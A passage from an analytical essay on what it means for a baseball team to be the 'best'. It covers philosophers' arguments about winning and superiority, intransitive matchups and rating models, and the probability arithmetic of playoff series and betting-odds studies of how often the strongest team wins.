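Later steps add records over five years and playoff results. From the fourth step on, the page's running totals are wrong because they count the five-year win-loss record twice and leave out the runs for the season itself. After five measures, the page has the 1970 Orioles ahead of the 1998 Yankees, 549 to 545, but the Yankees should lead, 553 to 545. The same error puts the 1907 Cubs ahead of the 1939 Yankees after six measures, 712 to 700, when the Yankees should lead, 707 to 695.

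Including five-year records also changes the question. Such records are useful for finding the club with the greatest run of success, or for estimating a team's strength from neighbouring seasons, but results from two years later are irrelevant to which team had the best single season.

### When the better team loses

Philosophers of sport have argued about winning and being better since at least 1999, when Nicholas Dixon published "On Winning and Athletic Superiority" in the *Journal of the Philosophy of Sport*. Hämäläinen (2013), in *Three Standards of Athletic Superiority*, sets out the argument in detail. It runs roughly like this:

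1. A central purpose of competitive sport is to determine which team is better.
2. The better team is the one with more athletic skill, which includes strategy, poise and toughness as well as physical ability.
3. Refereeing errors, cheating, gamesmanship and bad luck can all give victory to the less skilful team.
4. So the winner is sometimes not the better team, and a contest that ends this way has failed in its purpose.

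Dixon's example of bad luck is a soccer match in which one team dominates but keeps hitting the goalposts. Wind, mud and a badly placed referee stop its other shots, and the opponents win on a freak deflection. Dixon prefers championships decided over a whole season because short playoffs leave more room for such accidents and put so much weight on performing under pressure.

Dixon also considers a match with no bad luck or bad refereeing, in which Steffi Graf, the dominant tennis player of her time, has an off day and loses a Wimbledon final to an unranked opponent. He holds that the opponent deserves to win and is the better player that day, but that Graf is still better in another sense, since she would probably win nine matches out of ten. Hämäläinen objects that if past victories settle who is superior, we could name the better player before the match and there would be no point in playing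 it. He argues that the purpose of playing is to find the best player in that competition.

Both of them have a point, and they disagree mostly because they use "best" in different senses. Graf was the stronger player, but her opponent performed better in the match. The match still matters because it decides the title and adds a little evidence about strength.

Dixon's second premise fits baseball less well than his examples suggest. In soccer it may be possible to pick out the occasional match that luck spoiled, but in baseball luck affects every game and still accounts for about a third of the variance in win-loss records over a 162-game season. If a contest fails whenever luck gives victory to the weaker team, a large share of baseball games fail, and a season-long championship would fail fairly often too. Dixon's case for the long season then rests on its being a better measure than a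 short series. It is a better measure, but it doesn't guarantee that the best team wins.

Another philosopher, Erin Flynn, goes further in *Great Game! But Who Was Better?* (2025), arguing that close games cannot show which side was better, even on the day. If nobody can credibly say who has been better after 99% of a game, the last 1% won't settle it. Many people think the best games are close ones, which on this view makes those games the worst tests of which team is better. The seventh game of the 2025 World Series, which the Dodgers won in extra innings after Toronto had outscored them over the series, is a very clear example.

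### The champion as best team by definition

The opposite view is that the champion is the best team because the contest sets the standard. Many fans take this for granted. The Japanese philosopher Shigeki Kawatani defends a version of it against Dixon in *スポーツのエートス再考* ("Rethinking the Ethos of Sport", 2012).

Kawatani starts from Dixon's description of victory as an "operational definition" of superiority, meaning a clear public test that stands in for a vague everyday idea, as an IQ test does for intelligence. He finds this unstable because we introduced the contest to make up for our vague intuitions about who is better, and Dixon then uses those intuitions to judge whether the result was right.

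He adds that if superiority exists before the contest and independently of it, we can doubt any result. We can never rule out that the order of play, the venue or the time of day made the difference, so no contest would establish who was better. To avoid this conclusion, Kawatani proposes that contests create superiority. A runner's strong lungs and legs are only the material for being good at marathons, and the runner becomes good at them by racing. The winner is therefore the better runner, for that race and under those rules. In baseball, the Dodgers beat the Brewers four games to none in the 2025 playoffs, as Stats Crew records, so on Kawatani's view they would be the better team in that series, even though the Brewers had won more games over the regular season.

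Defining the best team as the champion has the advantages of needing no model, giving a definite answer, and judging teams by what they were trying to do. A manager who has secured a playoff place in September may rest his best pitchers because the title matters more to him than a few extra wins, so it seems unfair to judge him by his win total.

But the sceptical argument goes too far. A result can be evidence about strength without proving it, just as one poll is evidence about an election. Past results also help predict future ones, which would be odd if superiority came into being only when the game was played. Kawatani allows for prediction, since the "material" exists beforehand and differs between competitors. But then he agrees that, before a game starts, something about a team already makes it more likely to win, and he just declines to call it superiority. For baseball writers that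 something is strength, and it is what they usually want to know about.

Kawatani makes one exception, for games in which the officials misapply the rules. The result then doesn't properly determine who won, and so it doesn't determine who was better. The 1985 World Series is a good test of this exception. The St. Louis Cardinals led the Kansas City Royals three games to two, and led the sixth game 1–0 going into the bottom of the ninth inning. The umpire Don Denkinger called the Royals' first batter safe at first base, though television replays showed he was out. The Royals scored twice to win 2–1, and the next day they won the seventh game 11–0.

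Kawatani's exception seems to apply to the 1985 Royals, so they may not have been the best team by definition, because an umpire misapplied the rules at a crucial moment. But umpires get some ball and strike calls wrong in nearly every game. If any error cancels the result, hardly any game shows who was better, which is the scepticism Kawatani set out to avoid. If only decisive errors count, we have to ask what would probably have happened without them. Without the error, the Cardinals would probably have won that night, though they would still have needed two outs. To reason this way, we have to treat the teams' chances of winning as separate from the result.

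One could drop the exception and let the official result stand, whatever the umpires did. Hämäläinen counts the official result as one of three standards of superiority, along with the skill a team displays and what it achieves within the rules, whether or not the officials notice. He calls a contest a failure when these standards conflict. His approach gives a sensible account of the sixth game in 1985, which the Royals officially won partly because of a wrong call.

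The whole Series is easier to understand if we separate the senses of "best". The Royals were the champions, even though a replay shows that the call was wrong. They also performed better over the seven games if we judge by runs, outscoring the Cardinals 28 to 13. The Cardinals were probably the stronger team. Silver's ratings had them 46 points ahead before the Series, enough to make them 57% favourites in a single game at a neutral park. The wrong call matters most to people who want to use the title as proof that the Royals were better.

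Another problem with the definition is that it makes the best team depend on the playoff format. In 2022 the Dodgers won 111 games and lost to the 89-win San Diego Padres in the Division Series. As Ben Lindbergh points out in The Ringer's *If the MLB Playoffs Are Random, Why Do We Watch?*, the Dodgers would have gone straight to the World Series in the days when each league sent only its top team. Kawatani accepts this consequence and says that different rules test different kinds of superiority. That is consistent, but it means a league can change which team was "best" by adding a round.

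### What a championship is for

Stephen Finn defended playoffs in reply to Dixon in "In Defense of the Playoff System" (2009). Torres and Hager (2011), in *The Desirability of the Season Long Tournament*, summarise his case before criticising it. Finn distinguishes the goal built into sport, which is to measure and rank competitors, from the goals that people bring to it, such as enjoyment. He grants that playoffs measure strength less accurately than a long season, but he thinks they are still a good measure and that the drama and the better story can outweigh the loss of accuracy.

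Torres and Hager reply that the enjoyment proper to a sport comes from its own skills, so it makes no sense to sacrifice the measurement of those skills for excitement. They also doubt that knockout games are more enjoyable, citing rugby, where players and officials regard scoring tries as central to the game. In the final stages of the 2003 World Cup, penalties outnumbered tries by four to one, and the 2007 final had no tries at all. They add that playoffs make the regular season meaningless, since everyone starts again from nothing.

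The rugby evidence is weaker than they make it sound. Strong teams with strong defences meet in the last rounds, so tries might be scarce in those matches under any format. A fairer test would compare knockout games with league games between equally good teams. The complaint that teams start again in the knockout rounds does apply to baseball, although byes preserve a little of what a team earned over the season.

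Finn and his critics agree that the regular season is a more accurate measure of team strength than the playoffs. They disagree about how accurate a championship needs to be. A fan can side with Finn about the playoffs and still think the World Series winner is often not the strongest team.

In *You're the best around* (2016), Aaron Harper argues that critics of playoffs have too narrow an idea of the best team, because seasons and playoffs bring out different kinds of excellence. A season rewards depth and consistency, while a playoff series rewards teams that develop, peak at the right time, make the most of their best players and adapt to one opponent. He considers a hybrid, in which the regular season gives some teams an advantage in the playoffs, but rejects it in favour of "championship pluralism", with separate titles that rank equally.

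Harper is right that baseball's playoffs test something different from its season. The extra days off favour a team with great starting pitchers and a thin roster, so such a team is stronger in October than in June. This fits the definition of strength, which depends on stated conditions. But a best-of-seven series is a noisy test of October strength too.

Pluralism would also need fans to care about both titles. The National Hockey League already gives a trophy for the best regular-season record, but few fans value it as much as the Stanley Cup. In English soccer, by contrast, Torres and Hager note that people regard the winner of the season-long league, rather than the winners of the knockout cups, as the country's leading team. Which title carries more prestige seems to be mostly a matter of custom.

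Baseball custom favours the World Series winner as the best team, and writers who rank teams for the public tend to mix the meanings. MLB.com's *These are the 10 best teams of the decade* calls the Houston Astros the best team of the 2019 regular season and says one lost series doesn't change how good they were, but it also says it will go with the champion when in doubt. Lindbergh suggests that fans can't fully enjoy a title while thinking of it as a lucky run, so the playoffs depend on people agreeing to treat the winner as the best team. He quotes another writer, Joe Sheehan, who said after the Padres upset the Dodgers in 2022 that the Padres had played better and that nobody should look for a larger truth. Lindbergh adds that even this can be too generous to the winner, because teams sometimes win a series despite being outscored.

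### Does winning make a team better?

Bordner argues that rankings meant to show which team is better, all things considered, rest on three common assumptions, at least one of which must be false. One is that the winner of a game is thereby better than the loser. Another is that "better than" is transitive, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. These two conflict when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which happens often.

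An obvious solution is to say that A was better on the day it beat B, and that C was better on the day it beat A. Bordner replies that rankings are supposed to compare teams over a season, not a day. This reply works against using a single ranking for both the day and the season. It is much weaker against keeping two lists, one of strength on a given date and one of results over the season, because neither list requires the winner of each game to be the better team.

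A weaker assumption is that the better of two teams is the one that usually beats the other. Bordner tests it on the 1998 Yankees, who lost six of their 11 games against the Anaheim Angels, a team that missed the playoffs. Hardly anyone thinks the Angels were better. Luck can explain the result, since a team with a 65% chance of winning each game would lose at least six of 11 about 15% of the time.

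Bordner then asks what we would say if the Yankees had lost all 11. The same team would lose all 11 about once in 100,000 tries, so luck would no longer be a believable explanation. The Yankees could still have been the strongest team in baseball, because strength is the chance of beating an average opponent and the Angels were only one opponent. But it would be hard to deny that the Angels had been the better team when the two met.

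## Can all teams be placed in a single order of strength?

If the Angels really were the better team whenever they met the 1998 Yankees, no ranking from strongest to weakest could show the favourite in every game. Rating systems such as Elo and Bradley-Terry cannot represent such a case, because they give each team one number and compute each pair's chances from the difference between their numbers.

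### What a single number assumes

Suppose that A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 55% of the time. A system that rates each team with one number must then multiply the odds, which makes A a 64.7% favourite over C even if the two have never played.

Ranking teams requires weaker assumptions than giving each team a one-number rating. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, describe three forms of transitivity for win probabilities. If the chances of A beating B and B beating C are 60% and 55%, in either order, the strong form requires A to beat C at least 60% of the time, the moderate form at least 55%, and the weak form at least 50%. A one-number rating always satisfies the strong form. The weak form is the least that guarantees an order, so a league can have a consistent order of teams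 even when ratings give the wrong chances.

### Four teams without an order

Even the weak form fails in the league below. Each entry is the chance that the team on the left beats the team at the top.

| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | .55 | .45 | .60 | .533 |
| B | .45 | – | .55 | .65 | .550 |
| C | .55 | .45 | – | .70 | .567 |
| D | .40 | .35 | .30 | – | .350 |

A is the favourite against B, B against C, and C against A. If all four teams play each other equally often, C has the best average record, with about 92 wins in 162 games to B's 89, even though B beats C more often than not. C leads only because it does best against the weak team, D. Without D, the other three teams would be level at .500.

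Suppose another weak team, E, replaces D. A beats E 70% of the time, B beats it 65% and C beats it 60%. A becomes the best of the three and C the worst, although nothing about A, B or C has changed. If D and E both play, the three are level again. So which team is best depends on the opponents they face.

Ratings fitted to a long balanced season in the original league would put C about nine Elo points ahead of B and give it a 51% chance of winning when they meet. Its true chance is 45%, and more games would not correct the error, because no set of four ratings can reproduce the table.

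A cycle like this can arise even if teams don't adapt to each other. *Non-Transitive Patterns in Long-Term Football Rivalries* (Van Ours, 2024) describes three dice, each with three numbers that appear twice. Red has 2, 4 and 9, green has 1, 6 and 8, and blue has 3, 5 and 7. Every die averages 5, but because the numbers are spread differently around that average, blue beats red, red beats green, and green beats blue, each five times in nine.

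### What voting theory and tournament theory prove

The best-known cycle comes from elections. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet noticed that majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter's ranking is consistent. Suppose one voter ranks three candidates X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two votes to one.

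The same kind of cycle could occur in a sport where each game went to the team that was better at most of several skills. In baseball, though, hitting, pitching and fielding all contribute runs, and runs add up, so a large advantage in pitching can outweigh small disadvantages in the other two. Totals can always be put in order. Condorcet's example therefore proves that a cycle is possible in sport but gives little reason to expect one in baseball.

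In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved something more general. He considered rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one group ranking, and asked for three things:

- If every voter prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how voters order those two, and not on where they put Z.
- No single voter decides the result whatever the others want.

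No rule satisfies all three for every possible set of ballots. This theorem applies directly to a poll of experts, such as the vote behind MLB.com's power rankings. It doesn't apply directly to a season, because games show how often one team beats another, which is more information than a ranked ballot contains. The theorem also concerns rules that must work for any set of ballots, so it can't show that a particular league has no order. *Fair and consistent prize allocation in competitions* (2020) sensibly warns that anyone who borrows a voting rule for competitions has to justify it again there.

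Arrow's second condition is still useful for thinking about sport. The four-team league violates its sporting version, because the order of B and C depends on whether D is in the league.

In 1980, another economist, Ariel Rubinstein, studied tournaments in which every pair of players meets once and one of them wins. According to *Tournament design* (2024), a research review, he showed that counting wins is the only ranking rule that satisfies three axioms. The rule must ignore who the players are, losing must never give a better rank than winning, and a match must not affect the relative order of two players who were not in it.

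This is a good argument for deciding a balanced league by wins. It doesn't prove that the team with the most wins is the strongest, because the axioms take each result as given, luck included. It also doesn't cover baseball's unbalanced schedule. The last axiom is a poor one for estimating strength, because if the Yankees beat Boston, Boston's later games against other teams are evidence of how impressive that win was.

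Ratings don't solve this problem. *Ranking Participants in Tournaments by means of Rating Functions* cites a 1985 proof by Stob that, in a balanced tournament, ratings of the Bradley-Terry type rank players exactly as a count of wins does. So being able to fit ratings to a season and produce an order is no evidence that the teams have a single order of strength.

*Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2021) illustrates intransitivity with three rock-paper-scissors players, one who always plays rock, one who always plays paper and one who always plays scissors. If they play each other equally often, the Bradley-Terry model rates them equally and gives each player a 50% chance in every match, though the winner is certain each time. If rock meets scissors more often than the other pairs meet, the model ranks rock first.

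### Evidence from other sports

A cycle in results is weak evidence of a cycle in strength. At the 1994 soccer World Cup, Ireland beat Italy, Italy beat Norway, Norway beat Mexico and Mexico beat Ireland, but each pair met only once in the group. Three equal teams that play each other once will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. A league of 30 equal teams has 4,060 possible trios, so it would have about 1,000 cycles by luck. A useful test has to check whether the results differ from what a single set of ratings predicts by more than luck would explain.

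*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) presents a test of whether one rating per team can explain numerical results such as margins of victory. The test fits the ratings, compares each pair's average result with the difference between their ratings, and adds up the squared gaps. It rejected the single rating in all nine NBA seasons examined, from 2015–16 to 2024–25 without the pandemic season of 2019–20. If one rating per team were enough, luck would produce gaps that large less than once in 1,000 tries in eight of those seasons, and about 4% of the time in 2023–24.

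Singh and Davidov also compared their method with a 1940 test that counts cycles in the results. In a simulation with 30 teams and a known cyclic pattern, the new test detected the pattern 82% of the time and the old one only 8%. Failing to find cycles with the older test is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

Teams can still have an order of strength when no single set of ratings fits their results, as Singh and Davidov (2024) explain in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*. Their example can be adapted to runs. Suppose ratings put A half a run per game ahead of B, and B half a run ahead of C, so A is one run ahead of C. Now add a matchup effect of 0.3 runs that helps A against B, B against C, and C against A. The expected margins become 0.8 for A over B, 0.8 for B over C, and 0.7 for A over C. No set of ratings fits these margins, but the order is still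 A, B, C. A cycle appears only if the matchup effect is larger than one run, twice the gap between neighbours.

A season-long rating can also fail because teams change. If a basketball team loses its star in January, its December opponents faced a different team, and the gaps between its results and its rating will look like matchup effects. Singh and Davidov's own results fit this explanation fairly well. Of the teams they marked as involved in cycles in one season, 51% were marked again the next, compared with 39% of the other teams. Lasting differences in style should produce more carry-over than that.

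Forecasting provides another test, because a model that allows for matchup effects should predict new games better if those effects are real. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, compared such a model with Bradley-Terry on matches that were not used to fit either one. In professional matches of the computer game *StarCraft II*, their model picked the winner 76.6% of the time, against 71.3% for Bradley-Terry. In men's professional tennis from 2000 to 2018, Bradley-Terry did slightly better, with 65.8% against 65.2%.

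They suggest that *StarCraft* players can choose from many units and strategies, while top tennis players have to be good at everything because opponents quickly exploit any weakness.

Lee and Chen also estimate that 70% of trios of *StarCraft* players break the strong form of transitivity, but most of those trios can still be put in order. If each pair's chances were assigned at random, with no skill involved, 75% of trios would break the strong form. The better predictions are more convincing, but they concern a game whose designers built in units that beat each other in a circle.

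Van Ours looked for a lasting cycle in 401 soccer matches played since 1956 among the three leading Dutch clubs. With every win counted as three points, Feyenoord took 24 more points from PSV than PSV took from Feyenoord, PSV took 9 more from Ajax, and Ajax took 96 more from Feyenoord. He concludes that luck, form and quality can't fully explain the pattern, which developed mainly after 1990.

If two clubs are equal and draw a quarter of their matches, luck gives the difference in their points over 134 matches a standard deviation of about 30. In this triangle, only Ajax's lead over Feyenoord is well outside that range, so Ajax, PSV and Feyenoord could still have a single order of strength. The results do fit a single fixed rating per club poorly, but squads change completely over three decades, and it's hard to see what could have preserved a matchup effect through all those changes.

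### Do matchups matter in baseball?

Some matchup effects are likely in baseball. Most batters hit better against pitchers who throw with the opposite hand, so a team full of right-handed hitters should do relatively well against a team with several left-handed starters. Ballparks also differ in shape. The short right-field fence at Yankee Stadium helps left-handed power hitters, who pull the ball that way, and some visiting teams have more of these hitters than others.

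Other conditions affect the chances of winning without creating a cycle. A home advantage that is the same against every visitor can be added to the home team's rating, and FanGraphs' *Is Baseball the Least Random Sport?* reports that baseball's is the smallest among the sports compared. The starting pitcher matters much more, but a system can give each team a different rating each day, as FiveThirtyEight's did. A team that misses an opponent's ace all season through scheduling luck will wrongly appear to match up well against that opponent.

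A matchup effect of half a run per game would change a team's chance of winning by five percentage points, under the rule that ten runs are worth one win. Handedness is unlikely to have an effect that large, because a manager can change his lineup to suit the opposing pitcher.

Nahinsky looked for such effects in the season series between pairs of teams since 1900. His main example is the 1954 Chicago White Sox and New York Yankees. Against the other six American League teams, the White Sox won 87 of 132 games and the Yankees won 88 of 132, but the Yankees won 15 of the 22 games between the two. This could have happened by chance, without a bad matchup for Chicago. When two equal teams play 22 games, one of them wins at least 15 about 13% of the time, and the league had 28 pairs of teams, so a few results like this were to be expected.

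Nahinsky found that head-to-head records varied more than luck would produce, and he reports that the result is statistically significant in every decade. He puts the extra variation at about 1.5 games on average in an 18-game series, where luck has a standard deviation of 2.1 games.

The true matchup effect is probably smaller. Nahinsky adjusts each series for overall strength using the two teams' results against everyone else, but luck affects those results too. In an eight-team league, this adjustment raises the variance expected from luck by a third. Unless his calculation removes this extra variance, it alone would look like a matchup effect of 1.2 games. Changes in the teams during the season would add a little more to the apparent effect.

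Spearing and colleagues report a much larger effect. They added a matchup term for each pair of teams to the Bradley-Terry model and grouped the terms into a few levels to avoid estimating every pair separately. They fitted the model to 70% of the games in each American League season from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on the other 30%, using 100 random splits per season. It predicted better than Bradley-Terry in all nine seasons. Measured by log-loss, a score that is much worse for confident mistakes, its gain over tossing a coin was 2.8 times Bradley-Terry's. The gains of two older matchup models were about a quarter and a third larger than Bradley-Terry's.

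This gain is so large that it is hard to believe. For well-calibrated forecasts, the gain over a coin toss is about twice the average squared distance of the chances from 50%. By that conversion, the typical favourite had a 59% chance under the Bradley-Terry model and 65% under the matchup model. Matchups would then have to move a typical pair's chances by about 12 points, more than differences in strength do. That would be 2.2 wins in an 18-game series, 50% more than Nahinsky's estimate, which is probably already too high.

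The model also had very little data to learn from, because teams in different divisions met only five to seven times a season and 30% of those games were in the test set. Training on the first part of each season and predicting the rest would be a more convincing test than a random split.

Their clearest single case is also weaker than it looks. In 2018 the Baltimore Orioles, who lost 115 games, won 11 of 19 against the Tampa Bay Rays, who won 90. After regression to the mean, the two teams' records imply that Baltimore had about a 32% chance of winning each game. A team with that chance wins at least 11 of 19 games about once in 60 such series. The league had 105 pairs of teams, so one result like this could plausibly happen by chance.

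Overall, the evidence suggests that matchup effects in baseball are real but small, probably no more than about five points for a typical pair.

The table gives the share of trios in which matchup effects of that size would produce a cycle, assuming that team strength has a standard deviation of .060 and that the effects are independent across pairs of teams.

| Typical matchup effect, in percentage points | Wins in an 18-game series | Trios that form a cycle |
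|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 7% |
| 8 | 1.4 | 12% |
| 12 | 2.2 | 17% |

The cycles would mostly involve teams of nearly equal strength. More than nine in ten groups of three teams would still have an order at five points or less.

### Measuring every team against an average opponent

Teams can always be ordered by their chance of beating a fixed average opponent, even if there are cycles between particular teams, because that chance is a single number. Spearing and colleagues rank teams in much this way, by their average chance against everyone else in the league. This moved Tampa Bay from sixth to fifth in 2018, because the Rays' many games against Baltimore counted for less.

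The reply works, but the order means less than people usually expect. C leads the four-team league by this definition but isn't the favourite against B. Singh and Davidov make the same point about any ranking of teams that form a cycle, and suggest listing the opponents that are better and worse than each team.

The order also depends on which opponents go into the average, so Lee and Chen define a team's score relative to a chosen group of opponents. Replacing D with E shows how much this choice can matter in a small league. Any ranking based on an "average opponent" therefore has to specify that opponent, including how many of its starters are left-handed.

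Matchup effects have little influence on the overall order in a league of 30 teams. If they typically change a team's chance of winning by five percentage points and are independent of each other, they mostly cancel over 29 opponents, shifting the team's average by about one point, or 1.5 wins in a season. A different set of opponents could reorder teams that are a win or two apart, but would seldom reorder teams ten wins apart.

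Matchup effects matter more in a single playoff series, where they can't average out over many opponents. A team with the strength to win 100 games should win about 53% of games against a 95-win team, so a matchup effect of five percentage points for the weaker team would make it the favourite. Past meetings are little help in detecting such an effect, because even over 19 games between equal teams, luck alone gives the winning percentage a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

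## How often the strongest team wins the championship

Even without matchup effects, the stronger team often loses a playoff series, because a series lasts at most seven games. The expected frequency of these upsets can be calculated, and it broadly matches betting odds and past results.

### The arithmetic of a short series

Suppose that a team wins each game with probability p and loses it with probability q = 1 − p. Cook (2018) finds its chance of winning a best-of-seven by adding up the ways to do it. Winning in four games has probability p⁴. To win in five, the team must lose one of the first four games, which can happen in four ways, so the probability is 4p⁴q. There are 10 ways to win in six games and 20 ways to win in seven. The total is

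p⁴(1 + 4q + 10q² + 20q³)

which is 0.608 when p is 0.55. The same reasoning gives p²(1 + 2q) for a best-of-three and p³(1 + 3q + 6q²) for a best-of-five.

A team with a first-round bye must win a best-of-five series and then two best-of-seven series. If it has a 55% chance of winning each game, its chance of winning the championship is 0.593 × 0.608 × 0.608 = 0.219. A team without a bye must also win a best-of-three series, which lowers the chance to 0.126.

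| Chance in each game | Best of 3 | Best of 5 | Best of 7 | Title, with a bye | Title, without a bye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| 52% | 53% | 54% | 54% | 16% | 8% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 61% | 22% | 13% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 71% | 34% | 22% |

A bye helps a team about as much as an extra five percentage points of win probability in every game. A team that is evenly matched with its opponents but has a bye wins the title 12.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as a team without a bye that has a 55% chance of winning each game.

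Few teams win much more than 55% of their games in the playoffs, where all the opponents are good. Silver and the sportswriter Dayn Perry, in *Why Doesn't Billy Beane's Shit Work in the Playoffs?*, a chapter of the 2006 book *Baseball Between the Numbers*, give a 100-win team a 56% chance of beating a 90-win team in each game. With home advantage, the 100-win team wins a best-of-five series 63.1% of the time and a best-of-seven 64.5%. Those figures assume that the teams' records match their true strengths. Adjusting for regression to the mean lowers the 56% to about 54%.

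Lengthening a series raises the better team's chance of winning it only slowly. In *The Drunkard's Walk*, a book about chance, the physicist Leonard Mlodinow calculated how long a series must be for the better team to win it 95% of the time. A best-of-23 is enough if that team wins two-thirds of individual games, but it takes a best-of-269 if the team wins 55% of them. A 2018 blog post, *The Best Team Doesn't Always Win the World Series*, cites the book to explain why even the Boston Red Sox, who had won 108 games that year, were not guaranteed the title.

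Mlodinow's figure is easy to check. Over n games, a team with a 55% chance of winning each one averages 0.05n wins more than half, with a standard deviation of about 0.497√n. To win a majority 95% of the time, its average must be 1.645 standard deviations above half. That requires √n to be at least 16.4, so the shortest odd-length series is 269 games. A team would need 135 wins to take the series, which would usually last longer than a regular season.

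### Betting odds in four leagues

The table does not show how unequal real teams are. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2018), in *How Often Does the Best Team Win?*, estimated this for the top North American leagues in baseball, basketball (NBA), American football (NFL) and ice hockey (NHL). They used betting odds instead of results because a result records only who won, while the odds give a probability for every game and account for injuries, the ballpark and the starting pitchers.

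Betting odds need a small correction before they can serve as probabilities. In one example, the Chicago Cubs are at −127 against the Arizona Diamondbacks at +117. A bettor must risk $127 to win $100 on the Cubs, and so breaks even if they win 127 ÷ 227 = 55.9% of the time. The Diamondbacks' break-even figure is 100 ÷ 217 = 46.1%. These add up to 102%, and the extra 2% is the bookmaker's profit. Dividing each by 1.02 gives 54.8% and 45.2%.

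Lopez and his colleagues did this for nearly every regular-season game from 2006 to 2016, including 26,710 in baseball. They checked calibration by sorting the games into ten groups by probability, and found no sign in any league that the odds were biased. They then fitted a model in which

log-odds of a home win = home team's strength − visitor's strength + home advantage + error

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so an even game has log-odds of 0. The error covers factors specific to a single game, which in baseball are mostly the starting pitchers.

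In this model, a team's strength each week is a multiple of its strength the week before, plus a random change, and it changes in the same way each winter. Baseball's winter multiple is 0.62, so teams lose 38% of their distance from the average between seasons, compared with half in Silver's Elo system. The weekly multiple is 1.00, so nothing pulls a good team back towards the average during the season. The weekly changes are small, but over a season they add up to a standard deviation of nearly six wins. Some of that movement must come from bettors learning more about a team that has not changed.

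These are the main results. The chances against an average team come from converting the highest strength found in each league.

| | Baseball | Ice hockey | American football | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of strength, in log-odds | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Strongest team's chance against an average team | 62% | 71% | 87% | 87% |
| Home team's chance against an equal opponent | 54% | 55.5% | 58.9% | 62% |
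| Better team's chance in a typical game on neutral ground | 56% | 57% | 64% | 67% |
| Best team's chance of winning a simulated tournament | 17% | 19% | about 37% | about 37% |

At its peak, the strongest baseball team of those 11 seasons was about as strong as a 100-win team. The spread in strength among baseball teams is equivalent to about 7.4 wins a season, somewhat less than the roughly 9 that Palmer estimated from records. Bettors can't observe strength directly, so their estimates should lie closer together than the true strengths. The 56% figure may therefore be slightly low.

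The last row uses the same tournament format for every sport. Lopez and colleagues took the strongest 8 or 16 teams at the end of each season, seeded them by strength, and made every round a best-of-seven with home advantage for the higher seed. Real formats differ. The NFL plays single games, which makes its playoffs, by the study's measure, close to baseball's and hockey's in predictability. A 16-team baseball playoff would need series of about 75 games to be as predictable as the NBA's.

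The model gives each team one strength per week, which is a bigger weakness in baseball than in the other three leagues because the starting pitcher changes every day. Its forecasts for the final season were nearly as good as the odds in those three leagues but clearly worse than the odds in baseball. "The better team" in the table therefore means the better team on that day, including its pitcher.

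Robison (2022), in *How Often Does the Best Team Win the Title?*, simulated 10,000 seasons in each of six sports, again starting from betting odds. Because he assigned each team's strength, he could check whether the best team won. In every sport, it finished with the best record more often than it won the title, and the difference was unusually large in baseball because of the 162-game season. But he estimated the spread of team strength from single-game odds, so his estimate includes the daily effect of starting pitchers. Based on figures from Lopez and his colleagues, this makes baseball teams look about a quarter more unequal than they are, so his simulations probably overstate the best team's chances.

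Robison suggests best-of-11 series in every round, which would make baseball's playoffs resemble those of other sports. This would help the strongest team modestly. By the arithmetic above, a 55% team with a bye would win the title 25% of the time instead of 22%.

### What has happened in real playoffs

Nobody knows which team was strongest in any past season, so historical counts use the team with the best record as an imperfect substitute. Science News' *May the Best Team Win* describes a study in which the strongest team finished with the best record only about 30% of the time.

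The University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business counted the titles won by the team with the best record from the start of the wild-card era in the mid-1990s to 2015. Such teams won 19% of the time, exactly as often as the playoff team with the worst record. The Cubs then won in 2016 with the best record, and so did the Red Sox in 2018 and the Dodgers in 2020. The seasons under the present 12-team format are these:

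| Season | Best record | Result in the playoffs | Champion | Did the champion have a bye? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Los Angeles Dodgers, 111 wins | lost in the Division Series | Houston Astros | yes |
| 2023 | Atlanta Braves, 104 wins | lost in the Division Series | Texas Rangers | no |
| 2024 | Los Angeles Dodgers, 98 wins | won the title | Los Angeles Dodgers | yes |
| 2025 | Milwaukee Brewers, 97 wins | lost in the league championship series | Los Angeles Dodgers | no |
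| 2026 | Milwaukee Brewers, 103 wins | won the title | Milwaukee Brewers | yes |

Two titles in five seasons is more than the one expected from a 22% chance each season, but two or more would happen by chance about 30% of the time. Over the wild-card era, the team with the best record has won nine titles in 32 seasons, or 28%, which is a little above 22% and well within what chance would produce. The 2026 World Series matched the top seeds of both leagues, since Blue Jays Nation's *2026 MLB Postseason Preview* (2026) lists the Tampa Bay Rays first in the American League.

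Early playoff defeats for great teams are less surprising than they seem. In October 2022, the Dodgers and the 101-win Braves lost their Division Series on the same day. Robison calculated from the betting odds that there was about a one-in-seven chance that both teams would lose.

The Hardball Times' *Peephole Into the Postseason* counted every series from 1903 to 2013. The team with the better record won 147 and lost 126, or 53.8%. It won 53.9% of the individual games, slightly below the 54.4% expected from the log5 formula, which was again applied to unregressed records. Regressing the records lowers the expected share to about 53%, so the better teams did roughly as well as expected. An older count at Baseball Prospectus suggests that a longer series helps the better team a little. That team won 35 of 67 best-of-five series (52%) and 71 of 129 longer ones (55%).

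The length of past series also gives an estimate of how unequal the teams are, since lopsided series tend to end sooner. Baseball Prospectus found that the lengths of past series fit best if one team has a 58.3% chance of winning each game. This method can't settle much, because even that advantage would add only about two four-game sweeps per 100 series. One team or the other would sweep 14.6% of the time, compared with 12.5% if the teams were equal.

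All this suggests that the strongest team wins the title about one year in five. Leaving ties aside, each season has one champion and one strongest team, so about one champion in five was the strongest team.

### The secret sauce

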